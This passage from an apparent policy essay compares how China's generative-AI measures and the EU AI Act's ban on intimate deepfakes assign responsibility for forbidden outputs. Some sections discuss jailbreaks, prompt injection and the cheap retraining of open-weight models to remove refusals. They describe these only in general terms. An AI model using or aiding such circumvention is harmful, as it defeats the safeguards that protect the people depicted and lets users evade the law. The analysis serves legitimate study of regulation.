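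What counts as reasonable also changes over time. A provider may have had no reason to expect a new jailbreak, but its measures will be much harder to defend if the wording is public and still works a month later. The standard also rises as defences get cheaper. Anthropic's classifiers now need so little extra computing that a provider would struggle to argue that such a filter is too expensive.

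A duty to follow procedures also leaves the remaining risk with other people, since a weak model can pass a required test by luck. But procedures can produce records, which matter more when a model's answers vary. If a user complains about an answer that nobody can reproduce, an inspector can still check what happened, as long as the provider was required to keep the conversation.

### China's 2023 measures

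China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA) combине all three duties. Article 4 prohibits several kinds of content, such as incitement to subversion, with no exception for careful providers. It also requires "effective measures" on discrimination and accuracy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a provider probably can't argue that it merely passed on what a program wrote.

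In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) interpret China's measures as making providers liable for outcomes. The measures contain no exemption for providers that took enough care. They argue that the words "effective measures" don't create one either, because Chinese law usually judges effectiveness by results. As a comparison, they cite a law that requires anyone who makes noise to take effective measures against noise pollution. If they are right, a company that installs the best available filter has still not taken effective measures if its model produces forbidden text.

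The law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the measures were more lenient than this suggests, finding "greater tolerance for immature generative AI services" in the final version than in the draft of April 2023. The draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress, the final version requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities".

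The two interpretations are compatible, because a law can make providers liable for every violation and still punish most violations lightly. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. These steps would make little sense if a single violation normally closed the service. Under Article 21, other laws determine the penalty if they cover the violation. If they don't, the authorities issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault. They suspend the service only if the provider refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious. But some violations can also lead to criminal charges, so a cautious company would not rely on leniency.

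The duty to correct faults is much harder to meet with a model than with a list like WeChat's. Suppose the memorial chatbot answers a particular forbidden question once in every 1,000 attempts, and the company retrains it. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now lower, the company has to ask that question about 3,000 times without a failure. It also has to retest other subjects.

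Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, tagging rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. Tagging rules are the instructions for people who label training examples, and Article 8 requires them to be "clear, specific, and feasible". They are the closest thing a model has to a written content rule, so an inspector can learn a lot from them about what the company intended. But they don't show what the model learned from the examples.

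The regulator evidently accepts imperfect models. In early 2024, Yu reported in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that it had approved 40 models and applications. Yu asked four Chinese models political questions and, where possible, compared versions from an open platform with the companies' Chinese services. Two of the models, Qianwen and Baichuan, sometimes gave opposite answers when Yu repeated a question in the same language. All the models have changed since then, but the test standards introduced later also tolerate a limited share of failures. In practice, China seems to impose a strict duty of result but approve services that cannot fully meet it.

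Abiri and Huang argue that Chinese regulators may well have wanted to slow the development of generative AI, and they welcome the caution. If they are right about the motive, the regulators deliberately imposed a duty that providers can't fully meet. Such a duty keeps companies careful and lets the government choose which violations to punish, but providers can't tell from the law how many violations are too many.

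### The rules on humanlike chatbots

In April 2026 China issued rules on services that imitate human personalities, and they took effect on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that providers must warn users against excessive use and intervene when they detect addictive behaviour. They must not produce content that triggers extreme emotions in minors or encourages dependence that crowds out real relationships, and they must not train models on sensitive conversations.

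The prohibition on encouraging dependence is harder to build into a chatbot than a ban on discussing the memorial. A good-night message is harmless, but a thousand of them over a year might help make a lonely user dependent. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has no basis for blocking any of them. The provider would have to monitor the whole relationship and judge its effect on the user's life outside the app, most of which it can't observe.

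Several companies withdrew the features most exposed to the rules. Doubao and Qwen had let users create assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions with fixed personalities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Doubao announced it would remove this feature on 15 July. Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

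The timing suggests that the rules played a large part, but there may be other reasons. Doubao told users that it was adjusting its product. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), suggested that the companies wanted to prevent misuse and spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Both explanations fit the earlier calculation, in which a provider withdraws a feature that earns less than its expected penalties.

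A withdrawn feature can't break the rule, a guarantee that neither training nor filters can give. But withdrawal also removes the feature's lawful uses. Stanciuc says the rules spare workplace and productivity agents, yet the companies' announcements covered user-created agents in general, and users protested about losing their chat histories. Companions remained available elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. A separate app may be easier to design with the rules in mind, but it still has to meet them.

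California has taken a narrower approach. The Decoder reports that since the start of 2026 a state law, SB 243, has required providers of companion chatbots to block conversations about suicide and self-harm. A provider can test compliance with this rule more easily than with one about unhealthy dependence, because a conversation's subject is visible in its text. In the United States, users' families and others can also sue after harm has occurred, and OpenAI and Character.AI face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged dangerous emotional dependence.

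### The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio and the like, so it mainly concerns image and video generators, including those people use through a chatbot. Like language models, these generators learn from examples, and the EU's wording shows how a legislature can write a content rule for a system that nobody can fully control.

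According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market if generating the material is its intended purpose. The ban also applies to a general system that meets both of these conditions:

- Its design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
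- It lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" the material, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

The second condition is mostly a duty of care, along with a duty to correct faults. It could become a duty of result again if courts decided that a safeguard that sometimes fails doesn't "reliably prevent" the material. The law's recitals, which explain the legislature's reasons, weigh against that reading. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals don't bind on their own, but that courts interpret the articles in their light. Recital 12 counts measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider can therefore rely on evidence that violations are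 rare, and tests can supply that kind of evidence.

Neither the article nor the recital specifies how rare violations must be. China, by contrast, pairs a strict legal text with a standard that sets numerical thresholds for tests. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers one way to set a limit, by connecting the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk with "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from safety regulation. Under that principle, a provider that could halve its violations by using 1% more computing would normally have to do so, but it wouldn't have to double its computing to prevent one violation a year. The severity of the harm matters too, so regulators should expect more effort against child abuse material than against a minor offence.

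"Reproducible" is also hard to apply to a system whose outputs vary. If an image generator produces forbidden material once in 1,000 attempts, a user who keeps trying will eventually get it, though probably not on the first try. A provider that records its random seeds may be able to reproduce even a one-in-a-billion accident exactly. It would be odd if careful records made the provider more liable, so "reproducible" probably means that users can get such material again with reasonable effort.

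Better image recognition can't determine whether the person in a photograph consented. Two people may upload the same photograph with the same request, one with the subject's permission and one without. Only the first request is lawful, but the filter receives identical input. Under Recital 12, systems intended to make such images should have reliable ways to collect and demonstrate consent. A general image service will probably find it easier to refuse both requests.

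The wording changed before the law passed. The European Commission's original proposal contained no such ban, and the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament's version exempted developers and users who had "effective safety measures", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. A court might have judged effectiveness by results, as Abiri and Huang say Chinese law does. The final phrase, "reasonable and adequate", makes it clearer that a provider can comply even if its safeguards sometimes fail.

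The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €700 million on a turnover of €10 billion. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they knew exactly how the authorities would interpret it.

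Regulators were already investigating AI-generated sexualised images before the ban. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators, Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data. A provider may therefore have to answer for one image under several laws.

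### When a user or a third party defeats the safeguards

A violation can result from chance, a jailbreak, a prompt injection or altered weights, and the law may hold a different person responsible in each case. The table gives the most likely interpretation of the Chinese measures and the EU ban, but courts may disagree. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

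| Cause | Who answers under China's 2023 measures | Who answers under the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The provider | The provider, if the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards were inadequate |
| Jailbreak | The provider, and possibly the user | The provider on the same conditions, and a deployer who wanted the material |
| Prompt injection | The provider | The provider on the same conditions, but not a deployer who got the material by accident |
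| Altered weights | Whoever offers the altered copy to the public | Whoever puts the altered copy on the market, and possibly the original developer |

In China, a jailbreak doesn't clearly excuse the provider, because Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of whatever its service generates. Article 4 also applies to the "use" of these services, so the user may have broken the rules too. Providers must sign agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and obligations. An agreement can forbid jailbreaks and allow the provider to close an account, but it probably can't pass the provider's duties towards the state on to the user.

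Responsibility is less clear when one company builds a service on another's model. The measures' definition of providers includes those who supply generative AI through a programmable interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. If a travel company used such an interface for its museum chatbot, both it and the model's supplier might count as providers. Abiri and Huang argue that the supplier must accept liability for illegal content that its interface returns. The supplier controls the weights, while the travel company controls the system prompt and the web page, so neither can prevent every violation alone.

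EU law distinguishes more clearly between a careless provider and a malicious user. Under Recital 12, safeguards should withstand reasonably foreseeable circumvention, so a provider couldn't ignore a jailbreak that anyone can find online. If users get round a safeguard, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the problem. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system in order to make the forbidden material. Someone who makes such an image for personal reasons isn't a deployer, but the same conduct may violate other laws, including criminal law, according to Recital 15.

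The EU ban covers material that a system can produce "without requiring significant technical modification", but the text doesn't settle whether retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals counts as one. UK AISI has found that people can remove these refusals cheaply. Retraining seems significant because it changes the weights, but if "significant" refers to the effort involved, a cheap and well-known procedure may not count. The original developer could then be responsible for what altered copies produce, unless its other safeguards were good enough.

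Recital 12 lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards. Data cleaning is the most likely of these to keep working in downloaded copies, so a developer that intends to release its weights has a strong reason to rely on it. The recital also limits corrective measures to what is reasonable given how the developer released the system, with open-source releases as an example. This limit seems sensible, since a developer can't recall weights it has released.

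The Chinese measures leave a larger gap because they cover only services offered to the public. If someone runs an altered copy of a model on a personal computer and shows the answers to nobody else, there may be no provider. Other laws could still punish what that person does with the text.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

A government can also regulate who offers a service and who can use it. In China, Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese services also check users' phone numbers, which are often tied to identity cards, so a person who tries to jailbreak a service may be traceable by name. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal use to warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep records, and report to the authorities.

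These controls share many of the properties P1 attributes to ordinary software. Whether an account has a verified phone number is a written condition that an engineer can test without running the model. It can also apply the same way every time, whatever the temperature or the wording of the question. But it controls access to the chatbot and doesn't change what the chatbot writes. An identity check may discourage someone from attempting a jailbreak, but it doesn't prevent a violation that an innocent question produces by chance.

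Companies between the provider and the user can also enforce a rule. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times. These apps generate naked images of people from ordinary photographs. An app store can remove an app without judging each image. This works best when the app's main purpose is making forbidden material, because removing a general chatbot would also remove its lawful uses.

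Blocking a whole service is the least precise control. Article 20 of the Chinese measures allows the authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply. Abiri and Huang expect this to discourage some foreign companies from entering the market and make room for Chinese ones. They compare this to the earlier blocks on Google and YouTube. A block is easy to write as a condition in software, but if one answer in 1,000 breaks the rule, it withholds 999 permitted answers for every forbidden one.

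Blocking a website is also less effective against a model that people can copy. Yu reported in 2024 that China had blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, yet leading Chinese laboratories still published their models there. Anyone who got a copy elsewhere could run it without visiting the site.

### Whether partial enforcement is enough

If censorship works mainly through friction, as Roberts argued, a restriction can work even if some people evade it. Suppose a million people are mildly curious about a forbidden subject, getting an answer takes 20 rewordings, and only 2% of them persist. The restriction keeps the answer from 980,000 people. The other 20,000 get it, which would violate a guarantee but may be quite acceptable to the censor.

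A published jailbreak removes most of this effort, and perhaps 40% of the curious people would copy it. The number who get the answer would then rise from 20,000 to 400,000, although the model hasn't changed. To keep evasion difficult, the provider has to find and block published jailbreaks quickly, so the duty to correct faults may matter more to a censor than a perfect score before launch.

How much partial enforcement achieves depends on the harm. A government that fears mass protest may care little if a few thousand people see the material, provided most of the public doesn't. Intimate images harm the individuals they depict, so preventing each one is worthwhile even if others get through. If instructions would let one person kill many others, a single failure to block them could be a disaster, so a 98% reduction is much less reassuring.

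Some experts accept partial enforcement. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the EU ban to make intimate deepfakes harder to create and use, which he considers "a commendable goal in itself". He also thinks it should make large companies consider their safeguards more carefully. Yu judged in 2024 that Chinese controls had restricted what chatbots would say without destroying their ability to answer open-ended questions. Yu based this judgement on a small number of questions, but it shows why a government might consider an imperfect system a success.

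Others think that partial enforcement leaves too much harm. The people it is most important to stop are often determined users, who have the most reason to look for a jailbreak or an unrestricted copy. Entrevue also raises doubts about how the EU will enforce its ban against services hosted abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wants action before the harm occurs, and said that removing such images afterwards is far from enough, in a statement quoted in the Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. But she also spoke of holding providers to account if they don't make sufficient efforts, which is closer to a duty of care than a duty of result.

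Friction also harms people who aren't trying to break any rule. A student who asks an innocent question about a petition may accept the refusal and give up, while an experienced activist rewords the question until it works. In that case, the restriction blocks more of the permitted use than of the use it was meant to prevent. Access also becomes unequal, because some people may be able to avoid a restriction by asking in English or running an altered copy of the model, while others lack the English or the technical skill.

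A third group objects to the rules themselves, however well providers enforce them. Someone who believes that people in China should be free to read about 1989 has no reason to want a more reliable refusal, and will see a successful jailbreak as a benefit. Even widely supported rules can raise objections of this kind. The EU acknowledges in its recitals that its ban interferes with freedom of expression, but considers this justified. The Parliament approved the amendments containing the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The vote also covered other changes, so it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

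The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that EU legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. This is a reasonable concern for a rule that depends on words such as "reliably" and "adequate". Haste leaves more of their meaning for regulators and courts to decide later, and until they do, a provider has to guess how many failures the law allows.
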